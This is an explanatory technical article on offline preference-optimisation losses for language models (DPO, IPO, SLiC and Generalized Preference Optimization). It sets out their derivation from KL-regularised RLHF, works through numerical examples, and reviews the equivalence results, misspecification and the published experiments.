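# Offline preference optimisation with convex losses: DPO, IPO, SLiC and their relatives

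## What problem do offline preference losses solve?

Offline preference optimisation fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between responses. The training data is a fixed collection of prompts, each with two responses and a label marking the better one. Training raises the model's probability of the better responses relative to the worse ones, and the model generates no new text during training. The best-known methods are Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) and Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC). They are part of post-training, the work developers do on a model after its large-scale training on web text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides post-training into instruction tuning, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Offline preference losses are one way to do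 preference fine-tuning.

### Policies and preference data

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response y, made up of tokens t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, is the product of these:

π(y | x) = π(t₁ | x) × π(t₂ | x, t₁) × π(t₃ | x, t₁, t₂) × …

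A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 therefore has probability 0.02. Longer responses have tiny probabilities (200 tokens at 0.5 each come to about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹), so implementations add log probabilities instead of multiplying probabilities. All logarithms here are natural.

In reinforcement learning, where a system uses a numerical reward to improve its actions, such a distribution over actions is called a policy and written π. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) treats each token as an action. In preference tuning, however, the reward usually comes once, for the complete response, and the response doesn't affect the next prompt. For most purposes, then, the whole response to a prompt can be treated as a single action.

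Preference tuning usually follows supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of good example responses token by token. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the question-and-answer format well but does less for qualities such as tone, which Xiao and Zhu describe as hard to encode in explicit instruction-response pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, that comparisons are also often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Unlike a demonstration, a comparison also includes an example of what to avoid.

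After supervised fine-tuning, practitioners keep a frozen copy of the model as the reference policy, π_ref. Preference tuning changes a second copy, the policy π_θ with parameters θ, which starts from the same weights.

Each record in the preference dataset is a triple (x, y_w, y_l) of a prompt, the preferred response (w for "win") and the rejected one (l for "lose"). In the basic setup of Rafailov and colleagues, the supervised model writes both responses and human labellers pick the better one, but many datasets are made in other ways. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses the term behaviour policy, written μ, for whatever distribution the responses came from. μ can differ greatly from the reference policy. Lambert gives the example of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, whose developers took the preferred responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen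 3 model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, so μ is a mixture of two outside models.

### The two-stage pipeline

DPO and its relatives grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After supervised fine-tuning is finished and the comparisons have been collected, RLHF has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model to the comparisons, then train the policy to score well on it.

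A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, r(x, y). Developers commonly build it from a language model by adding a small linear layer, which turns the network's internal representation of the last token into a score. The labels contain no scores, only choices, so fitting the network requires an assumption about how scores lead to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

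P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a difference of 1 gives about 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Only the differences between rewards matter, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the probabilities.

Fitting the reward model then means making the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over the dataset of

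−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

This is logistic regression, with the difference in rewards as the predictor and the rater's choice as the outcome. A pair with equal rewards adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the loss. A pair adds about 0.05 if the preferred response's reward is 3 higher than the other's, and about 3.05 if it is 3 lower.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every response has a single score, so the responses to a prompt can be ranked. This assumption fails when most raters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C and most prefer C to A. Tang and colleagues trace this problem to the goal of maximising a reward, which assumes a total order over responses. Where no such order exists, they point to game-theoretic solutions such as a Nash equilibrium.

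In the second stage, developers train the policy to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

where E denotes the average over prompts and over responses y drawn from π_θ. The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. For a given prompt it is the average, over responses that π_θ itself generates, of

log [π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

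The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets its price.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, the reference gives each a probability of 0.5, and training has moved the policy to 0.9 and 0.1. The policy's divergence from the reference is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, which is about 0.37. If the rewards are 1 for the first response and 0 for the second, the expected reward rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The move improves the objective only if 0.37β is less than 0.4, so β must be below roughly 1.09. With a larger β, the policy has to stay closer to the reference.

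The direction of the divergence also matters, since exchanging the two policies in this example gives 0.51 instead of 0.37. As Lambert explains, in the direction RLHF uses, the penalty is large when the trained policy puts substantial probability on text that is very unlikely under the reference. This divergence is an average over the trained policy's own responses, so estimating it in the ordinary way requires fresh samples from that policy, which offline methods don't have.

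Without the penalty, the policy that maximises this objective would put all its probability on whichever response has the highest score, whether or not the score is right. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. First, a reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was fitted to, so a policy that moves far from them ends up maximising a score that no longer reflects quality. Second, the penalty preserves variety in the model's output, which could otherwise collapse onto single high-reward answers.

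### What "offline" leaves out

The second stage requires the most computation. Text consists of discrete tokens, so developers cannot simply differentiate the objective through the generated response. They use reinforcement learning instead, typically an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). At each step, the current policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the reference policy supplies the probabilities for the KL term. A value network estimates the reward to expect from a partly written response, and subtracting this estimate from the actual reward makes the updates less noisy. Training therefore involves four networks and requires generating text throughout.

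Offline preference optimisation replaces the two stages with a single supervised problem on the stored pairs. Training involves no sampling and no reward or value network, only the policy and the reference model. The reference model's probabilities for the stored responses never change, so developers can compute and save them once instead of keeping the model in memory. According to Lambert, this halves peak memory compared with running both models side by side.

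The word "offline" also has a broader meaning. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to any RLHF that relies on a preference dataset collected beforehand, and reserves "online" for training that gathers new comparisons as it runs. By that definition, PPO run against a reward model fitted to old comparisons is offline, even though the policy generates new responses at every step. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) classifies methods by how their training examples are produced, so PPO is online and DPO on a fixed dataset is offline. The narrower sense, in which the trained model generates no new responses, suits DPO, IPO and SLiC.

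### From four probabilities to one number

With no reward network, the loss needs something else to measure how well the policy agrees with a label. Offline methods use the policy's own probabilities. For any response, the log ratio

log [π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

is positive if training has made the response more likely than it was under the reference, and negative if training has made it less likely. The margin, ρ, is the log ratio of the preferred response minus the log ratio of the rejected one:

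ρ = log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]

Take a pair with these probabilities (far larger than those of real responses, though the arithmetic is the same):

| Response | Reference policy | Trained policy | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred, y_w | 0.10 | 0.15 | log 1.5 ≈ 0.41 |
| Rejected, y_l | 0.20 | 0.10 | log 0.5 ≈ −0.69 |

The margin is 0.41 − (−0.69), or about 1.10. The odds of the preferred response against the rejected one were 1 to 2 under the reference and are 3 to 2 under the trained policy. They have tripled, and the margin is the logarithm of 3. At the start of training the two policies are identical, so every margin is zero.

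Most formulas use the scaled margin u = βρ, where β is the coefficient from the KL-regularised objective. With β = 0.1, the pair above has u ≈ 0.11. The margin is scaled by β because, for the policy that maximises the objective, βρ equals the difference between the two responses' rewards, so it can replace that difference in the reward model's loss. When the reward model is fitted by logistic regression, this substitution gives DPO.

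### Choosing a curve

Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, can't minimise the most obvious score for a policy on the dataset, which is the number of pairs with a negative margin. Plotted against the margin, each pair's contribution to this count is a step, at 1 for negative margins and 0 for positive ones. Gradient descent changes the parameters in whichever direction lowers the loss, and on the flat parts of the step no small change lowers it. Researchers in statistical classification met the same obstacle decades ago and replaced the step with a smoother convex curve. Tang and colleagues show that DPO, IPO and SLiC all do this by applying a convex function f to the scaled margin u and minimising the average of f(u) over the dataset.

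A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A bowl has this shape, and so does a playground slide that starts steep and levels out towards the ground. From left to right, the slope of a convex curve never decreases, so the curve cannot have a shallow dip in one place and a deeper one elsewhere. This holds for the loss as a function of the margin, but the margin depends on the network's parameters in a complicated way, so training a language model with a convex f is still a non-convex problem.

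Convex losses differ in how they treat a pair whose margin is already large. Some have a minimum at one particular margin, so the loss grows as a pair moves past it. Others keep decreasing slightly however large the margin becomes. The choice of f therefore determines which policy training aims at, and it matters most when a dataset has only one label per pair and no information about how strong the preference was.

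It is also unclear how firmly an offline loss keeps the policy near its reference, because the loss involves only responses from μ, while the KL penalty is an average over the trained policy's responses. Because the margin is a difference, it can grow while the preferred response becomes less likely. A fixed dataset may also contain few responses like those the policy writes after training has changed it.

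## How does reinforcement learning become a classification loss?

The KL-regularised objective has an exact solution, a formula that gives the best policy for any reward function. Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO by using this formula in reverse. They start from a policy, work out the reward function for which that policy is best, and put that reward into the usual loss for fitting a reward model.

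### The best policy for a known reward

Take a single prompt and write π(y) for π(y | x). For this prompt the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log (π(y) / π_ref(y))]

where the sum runs over all possible responses. The solution is older than DPO, and the way to find it is to turn the whole objective into a single KL divergence. Taking out the factor −β gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) [log (π(y) / π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β]

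Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the two terms in the bracket combine into one logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

This sum would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution over responses. Its values generally don't add up to 1, but dividing them by their total, Z, fixes that:

Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

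The old denominator equals Z × π*(y). Log Z is the same for every response, so it comes out of the sum:

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Z depends on the reference policy, the rewards and β, but not on π, so changing π can raise J only by shrinking the divergence from π*. That divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when π and π* are identical, so π* is the optimum. π* multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

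Here is a prompt with three possible responses and β = 1:

| Response | π_ref | Reward | π_ref × exp(r) | π* | log (π*/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.784 | 0.450 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.173 | −0.550 |
| C | 0.2 | −1 | 0.074 | 0.042 | −1.550 |

The fourth column sums to Z ≈ 1.733, so the maximum of J is log 1.733, or about 0.55. Staying at the reference gives 0.30, and putting all the probability on A gives 1 − log 2, or about 0.31. With β = 10 the optimum would be close to the reference, at (0.535, 0.290, 0.175), and with β = 0.1 it would put more than 99.99% of the probability on A.

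Nobody can compute Z this way for a real language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different responses of exactly 100 tokens, and each would need a reward and a reference probability. Z can also be estimated by averaging exp(r/β) over samples from the reference policy, but Rafailov and colleagues note that this too takes a lot of computation. With β = 0.1, a response whose reward is 1 higher than another's counts about 22,000 times as much in the average, so a few rare responses can dominate the estimate.

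### From the optimal policy to the DPO loss

Solving the formula for the reward, and restoring the prompt to the notation, gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

In the example, A's reward is 0.450 + 0.550 = 1. We can't calculate this from the two policies without knowing Z, but we can calculate the difference between A's reward and B's, which is 0.450 − (−0.550) = 1. The term β log Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels.

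The Bradley–Terry model uses only such differences. Substituting the log ratios into it gives the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(β log [π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log [π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)])

For A and B this is σ(1), or about 0.73, the same as the rewards themselves give. The optimal policy is unknown, so DPO puts the trainable policy π_θ in its place and looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. The loss is the average over the dataset of

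−log σ(β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

The expression inside σ is the scaled margin u, so DPO is the same logistic regression used to fit a reward model, with β log [π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] as the score of each response. Rafailov and colleagues call this score the implicit reward.

The loss has no separate KL term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the reference policy builds in the KL constraint implicitly. The derivation also extends to rankings of several responses. The Plackett–Luce model, which generalises Bradley–Terry to rankings, also depends only on reward differences, so Z(x) still cancels.

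### What one training step does

The derivative of −log σ(u) with respect to u is −σ(−u). The reference probabilities are constants, so the gradient of the loss for one pair is

−β σ(−u) [∇ log π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l | x)]

Gradient descent moves the parameters in the opposite direction. The bracket therefore pushes the preferred response's log probability up and the rejected one's down, and the weight βσ(−u) sets the strength of the push. (The two responses share parameters, so the preferred one can still lose probability while the margin grows.)

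The factor σ(−u) is the probability of the wrong label under the implicit rewards. It is 0.5 at the start of training (u = 0), about 0.95 for a pair with u = −3 and about 0.05 for a pair with u = 3. Pairs that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore have little further effect. The margin needed depends on β. With β = 0.1, reaching u = 3 requires a margin of 30, so the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one must grow by a factor of about 10¹³. With β = 0.5, a factor of about 400 is enough. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.5 for summarisation and 0.1 as their default.

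"Direct Preference Optimization" also reports an experiment without the weight, in which training raised log π_θ(y_w | x) and lowered log π_θ(y_l | x) at full strength throughout. On summarisation prompts, the resulting model produced long strings of the word "when". A log probability has no lower limit, so without a weight that fades, training can keep lowering the log probability of rejected responses indefinitely.

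### Which rewards can a policy represent?

Writing the reward as a log ratio might seem to exclude some reward functions, since a policy's probabilities have to sum to 1 and rewards don't. Rafailov and colleagues show that nothing of importance is lost. They call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x) for some function f. Two lemmas follow:

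- Equivalent reward functions give the same preference probabilities, because f(x) cancels in every difference.
- Equivalent reward functions have the same optimal policy, because the extra factor exp(f(x)/β) appears in both the numerator of π* and in Z(x).

Preference data therefore cannot distinguish equivalent rewards, and choosing between them does not change the policy. By the representation theorem, each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one member of the form β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], provided β is positive and the reference gives every response a positive probability. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward function in the class gives this member. For the rewards (1, 0, −1) above, the result is (0.450, −0.550, −1.550).

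### When the two methods agree

DPO and the two-stage pipeline arrive at the same policy if both work perfectly, which requires several conditions to hold. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) treats the equivalence itself as conditional.

First, the raters' choices must follow the Bradley–Terry model. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a larger network cannot remove the error that results when the choices don't follow it.

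Training also has to find the minimum of each loss. This is easier for log-linear policies, in which a response's log probability is a weighted sum of fixed features, apart from the normalising term. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) shows that the DPO loss is then strongly convex in the parameters, so it has a single minimum. For other policies, including neural networks, the loss is generally non-convex, and gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the minimum.

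The data must also cover the responses. Suppose raters in the three-response example compare only A with B. The loss then depends on the policy only through the ratio of A's probability to B's, so the policy (0.082, 0.018, 0.900) achieves the same loss as the optimum, even though it puts 90% of its probability on the worst response. Two-stage training has the same problem, because a reward model fitted to these comparisons could give C any score, and a score of about 4.3 would make this policy optimal.

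Finally, the derivation assumes an unrestricted policy class, meaning that π_θ can be any distribution over responses. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that DPO and two-stage RLHF have the same solutions under a weaker condition. The first stage's reward models must be the same set of functions as the implicit rewards of the available policies, and the best policies must be in the available class. The result assumes exact optimisation and holds whatever the size or coverage of the dataset.

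### When the policy class is too small

A network with a fixed number of parameters cannot represent every distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the available policies typically include the reference model but may not include the optimum of the KL-regularised objective. Even a pass-or-fail reward can define a target that no autoregressive model (one that writes token by token) can match.

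*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains why the optimal policy may be harder to represent than the reward. A reward model only has to score finished responses, while the optimal policy's probability for each token also depends on everything that could follow it. Suppose β = 1 and the reference policy is equally likely to begin a response with token S or token T. After S, it produces an ending with reward 2 in 10% of cases and an ending with reward 0 otherwise. After T, every ending has reward 0.4. The average reward is higher after T, yet the optimal policy begins with S about 52% of the time, because after S it produces the ending with reward 2 in 45% of cases instead of 10%. To get the first token's probability right, the network has to represent this calculation over all the continuations.

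When the optimum is out of reach, DPO settles for a compromise, and Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out which one. With unlimited Bradley–Terry data, DPO minimises

Σ n(y, y′) × KL(p_true(y, y′) ‖ p_θ(y, y′))

Here p_true is the real probability that raters prefer y to y′, p_θ is the probability computed from the implicit rewards, and n(y, y′) is the number of times the pair appears in the dataset. If some available policy matches every preference probability, the sum can reach zero whatever the counts are. Otherwise DPO gives more weight to frequent pairs and fits rare ones less accurately.

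Their example has three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, with true rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a reference that gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Raising y₁ above y₃ therefore always lowers y₂. Suppose that nearly all comparisons are between y₁ and y₃. The true reward difference in that pair is 1, and DPO matches it by setting θ to about 1/β. This makes y₁'s implicit reward 2 higher than y₂'s, when its true reward is 1 lower. With β = 10, the resulting policies are approximately these:

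| Response | True reward | Reference | DPO | Two-stage RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 2 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| y₂ | 3 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| y₃ | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Average reward | | 2.00 | 1.97 | 2.02 |

DPO has lowered the probability of the best response and made the policy worse than the reference. More data wouldn't help, since the example already has unlimited data and perfect minimisation. A reference that covers the responses better wouldn't help either, since this one is uniform. Changing the mix of pairs would help, because DPO would move θ in the right direction if most comparisons were between y₁ and y₂. The RLHF column shows the result when the first stage has learned the true rewards and the second stage picks the θ that maximises the objective itself.

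A policy with one parameter is far more restricted than a language model. The example proves that the failure is possible, but not that it is common. The general analysis by Gopalan and colleagues also relies on a linear approximation that is accurate when β is large and the policy stays near its reference.

Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of every response in the dataset. A penalty restricts these numbers to reward changes that, near the reference, do not change which policy RLHF would choose. In the example, the true rewards (2, 3, 1) split into (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the policy can represent, and (2.5, 2.5, 1), which the extra numbers account for. The first part gives θ = −0.05, close to the RLHF solution.

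The gains on real models were large in some tests. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro. Accuracy was 25.4% before preference training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. IPO beat AuxDPO in one test with a 1-billion-parameter model. The experiments had no RLHF baseline, so they don't show whether AuxDPO improved accuracy by coming closer to the RLHF policy, as the theory predicts.

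A restricted policy class favours the two-stage pipeline, but a restricted reward model favours DPO. Shi and colleagues compare the two under unlimited data and exact optimisation, measuring each policy by the KL-regularised objective with the true reward:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimum | Equal | DPO at least as good |
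| Policy cannot | RLHF at least as good | Either can be better |

They checked these predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using a version of DPO that collects new comparisons during training. RLHF did better when they froze the first half of the policy's layers, and DPO did better when they instead weakened the reward model by training only its last layers. These experiments are small, and freezing layers is only a rough way to imitate a network that is too small for its task.

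Reward modelling and DPO can perform differently on limited data even when both networks are large enough. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which the reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, the error of a reward model that exploits this sparsity can shrink in proportion to k log d / n, while the error of DPO's implicit reward shrinks no faster than d / n. DPO can't exploit the sparsity because the optimal policy mixes the reward with the reference model's predictions about later tokens, and the mixture is not sparse. In their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, ordinary reward models also outperformed DPO's implicit rewards when data were scarce.

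### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues originally tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the first task, GPT-2 Large continued film reviews and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. This let them plot each policy's reward against its KL divergence from the reference. Across 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO reached the highest reward at every level of divergence.

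Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's advantage over PPO here to a weak reward model. That can't be the full explanation, because DPO also beat PPO runs that used the classifier's true scores. No policy can beat the optimum of the objective with the true reward, so those PPO runs must have fallen short of it.

The second task was summarising Reddit posts with the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, each at its best sampling temperature (which controls how random the output is). Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which were not in either model's preference training data, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's did so 26% of the time.

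For the third task, dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless responses. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose responses improved on the preferred ones in the dataset. It roughly matched a procedure that needs much more computation, which generates 128 responses and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. The comparison with PPO was weaker here. The publicly available PPO model they tried did no better than the untuned base model, so they used the 128-response procedure as a rough substitute for PPO.

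## What do DPO, IPO and SLiC have in common?

DPO takes the logistic loss used to fit a reward model and replaces the reward difference with the policy's scaled margin u. Tang and colleagues make the same substitution with a general function f instead of the logistic loss, and call the resulting family Generalized Preference Optimization (GPO). DPO, IPO and the usual form of SLiC are special cases.

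### Reward learning as classification

A binary classifier predicts a label ℓ, either +1 or −1, for an input z. It computes a real number g(z) and predicts the label with the same sign. The product ℓ × g(z) is positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong, so a classification loss can take the form f(ℓ × g(z)), averaged over the examples.

For preference data, the input is a pair of responses (y₁, y₂), and the label is +1 if the rater prefers y₁ and −1 if the rater prefers y₂. A general classifier could compare the two texts in any way. A reward model scores each response separately, so its output for the pair is r(y₁) − r(y₂). Multiplying this by the label always gives the preferred response's reward minus the rejected one's, and the loss for reward learning is the average over the dataset of

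f(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Replacing the reward difference with the scaled margin gives the GPO loss, which is the average of f(u). The recipe doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model. That model is a reason to choose the logistic f, because it makes the loss a log-likelihood, but a classifier can use other curves. Tang and colleagues list six:

| Classification loss | f(u) | Offline method |
|---|---|---|
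| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−u)) | DPO |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − u) | SLiC |
| Squared | (u − 1)² | IPO |
| Exponential | e^(−u) | New in GPO |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − u)² | New in GPO |
| Savage | 1 / (1 + e^u)² | New in GPO |

The logistic loss is −log σ(u) in another form. The hinge loss comes from support vector machines, which separate two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. The exponential loss comes from AdaBoost, an algorithm that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one.

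Part of this unification is older than GPO. In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) described DPO as logistic regression on preference data and SLiC as almost a support vector machine. Winata and colleagues point out the similarity between the two frameworks.

All six curves replace the step function that counts negative margins. The hinge, squared, exponential and truncated quadratic losses are at least 1 whenever u is zero or less, so the average loss is at least the share of pairs with a negative margin. If the average hinge loss is 0.2, for example, at most 20% of the pairs have a negative margin. The logistic loss has the same property when divided by log 2, and the Savage loss when multiplied by 4.

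### Two notations for IPO

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, introduced IPO with a regularisation coefficient τ instead of β. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) gives the loss for one pair in that notation as

(ρ − 1/(2τ))²

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) writes the same target as τ⁻¹/2. (The half arises because the derivation averages a target of 1/τ for one ordering of the pair and 0 for the other.) GPO's version is

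(βρ − 1)² = β² (ρ − 1/β)²

This is smallest at ρ = 1/β, so the two versions have the same target when β = 2τ. For example, τ = 0.1 corresponds to β = 0.2 and a target margin of 5, which multiplies the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one by about 148. Using 0.1 as β by mistake doubles the target to 10 and multiplies the odds by about 22,000. The factor β² changes the size of the gradient but not the location of the minimum, so a learning rate that suits one version may not suit the other.

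### What the slopes do during training

For any f in the family, the gradient of one pair's loss has the same form as DPO's, with the slope f′(u) in place of −σ(−u). A negative slope makes gradient descent increase the margin, and a positive slope makes it reduce the margin. The table gives the value of each loss at four scaled margins, with the slope in brackets:

| Loss | u = −2 | u = 0 | u = 1 | u = 5 |
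|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 2.13 (−0.88) | 0.69 (−0.50) | 0.31 (−0.27) | 0.007 (−0.007) |
| Hinge (SLiC) | 3 (−1) | 1 (−1) | 0 (corner) | 0 (0) |
| Squared (IPO) | 9 (−6) | 1 (−2) | 0 (0) | 16 (+8) |
| Exponential | 7.39 (−7.39) | 1 (−1) | 0.37 (−0.37) | 0.007 (−0.007) |
| Truncated quadratic | 9 (−6) | 1 (−2) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Savage | 0.78 (−0.18) | 0.25 (−0.25) | 0.07 (−0.11) | 0.00004 (−0.00009) |

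Slopes are best compared within a row, because multiplying f by a positive constant changes all its slopes without changing which policy minimises the loss. Every pair starts at u = 0, so the slope there is a natural unit for measuring the others in that row.

A hard pair is one that training has so far moved in the wrong direction. The hinge loss pushes such a pair exactly as strongly as it did at the start. At u = −2, the logistic loss pushes it 1.8 times as strongly as at the start, the squared and truncated quadratic losses 3 times, and the exponential loss 7.4 times. At u = −10, the logistic push is still only twice its starting strength, while the exponential push is 22,000 times as strong, so a single pair can outweigh thousands of others.

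Some pairs are hard because their labels are wrong, and pushing strongly on these is harmful. The Savage loss pushes a pair at u = −2 only 0.74 times as strongly as at the start, and a pair at u = −10 hardly at all. Its designers intended it for data with outliers. *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) reviews proofs that boosting with convex losses is not robust to random label noise, along with experiments in which non-convex losses did better. It cautions that the robustness might come from the loss, the algorithm or their combination. These results concern boosting, which builds a classifier in stages, and may not carry over to language models.

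For pairs with a positive margin, the losses differ in when they stop pushing the margin higher. The squared, truncated quadratic and hinge losses all stop at u = 1. The logistic loss still pushes at about half its initial strength at u = 1 and about 1% at u = 5. Its gradient never quite reaches zero, so a pair's margin can keep growing if training visits the pair often enough.

Of the six losses, only the squared loss can push u back down. At u = 5 its slope is +8, four times the size of its initial slope, so training lowers the preferred response relative to the rejected one. A pair at u = 5 has the same loss as one at u = −3, although the policy agrees with the label in the first case and disagrees in the second. A pair can overshoot even if its own updates don't push it that far, because all responses share parameters and updates for other pairs also move it.

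### Savage is not convex

Tang and colleagues list Savage with the convex losses, but the table above shows that it isn't one. Its slope falls from −0.18 at u = −2 to −0.25 at u = 0, which cannot happen on a convex curve. The curve is steepest at u = −log 2, or about −0.69. It is convex to the right of that point and bends the other way to its left, where it flattens out towards a height of 1. *SPLBoost* (2017) describes this as trading convexity for boundedness. (It writes the loss as 1/(1 + e^(2v))², so its v is half of u.)

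All pairs start in the convex part of the Savage loss, so early in training it behaves much like the other losses. It differs for pairs that move far in the wrong direction, where its gradient shrinks almost to zero.

### Why f must decrease at zero

Tang and colleagues require f to be convex and to satisfy f′(0) < 0. The second condition means that the first update raises the margin and that any minimum of f lies at a positive u. Convexity alone would allow u², whose minimum is at u = 0, where training starts, so the reference policy would already be optimal. It would also allow e^u, and minimising that would train the policy to favour the rejected responses.

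The condition also covers raters who disagree. Suppose a fraction p of them prefer y₁ to y₂, and let u be the scaled margin with y₁ counted as the preferred response. The expected loss for this pair is

p f(u) + (1 − p) f(−u)

The expected loss has slope (2p − 1) f′(0) at u = 0, which is negative if p is above one half. Since this loss is convex, any minimum must then lie at a positive u, so the pair ends up in the order that most raters prefer. Statisticians call this property Bayes consistency. The Savage loss also has it, because its expected loss, p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² with q = σ(u), is smallest at q = p.

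The argument assumes that training can set the margin of each pair independently. A reward model can't do this, because three responses form three pairs but have only two independent reward differences. When the raters' preferences form a cycle, the reward model must get at least one pair wrong. Tang and colleagues conjecture that part of the result still holds in practice when the Bradley–Terry model is roughly right.

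### The equivalence theorem

Rafailov and colleagues justified DPO by showing that it leads to the same policy as two-stage training when raters follow the Bradley–Terry model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that this correspondence holds more generally. Tang and colleagues extend it to other choices of f in their Theorem 1. They show that the policy that globally minimises the GPO loss also optimises the KL-regularised objective, for a reward function that globally minimises the reward-learning loss with the same f.

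The proof matches policies with reward functions in both directions:

1. Take any policy and use its implicit rewards as the reward function. The differences between these rewards are the policy's scaled margins, so the reward-learning loss equals the GPO loss.
2. Take any reward function and form its optimal policy. The scaled margins of this policy are the differences between the rewards, so the two losses are again equal.

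The two losses can take the same set of values, so they have the same minimum value, and a reward function that minimises one corresponds to a policy that minimises the other.

Neither step uses convexity or the Bradley–Terry model, so the theorem also applies to the non-convex Savage loss and to preferences that no reward function can describe. With such preferences, the offline method and the two-stage method make the same error.

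The theorem also relates each offline method to RLHF with a reward model fitted using the same loss: the usual logistic loss for DPO, the squared loss for IPO, and the hinge loss for SLiC with the reference policy in its margin. These reward models generally differ, so the theorem does not imply that the three methods lead to the same policy.

The theorem also assumes that a global minimum exists. Suppose a prompt has two responses and every rater prefers y₁. With the logistic loss, a larger reward difference always lowers the loss, so there is no minimum. With the hinge loss, every difference of 1 or more minimises the loss. If β = 1 and the reference gives each response a probability of 0.5, policies that give y₁ a probability of 0.74 or 0.999 are both optimal. Training from the reference will probably stop near 0.74, but the theorem doesn't determine this, since it depends on the starting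 point and the training algorithm.

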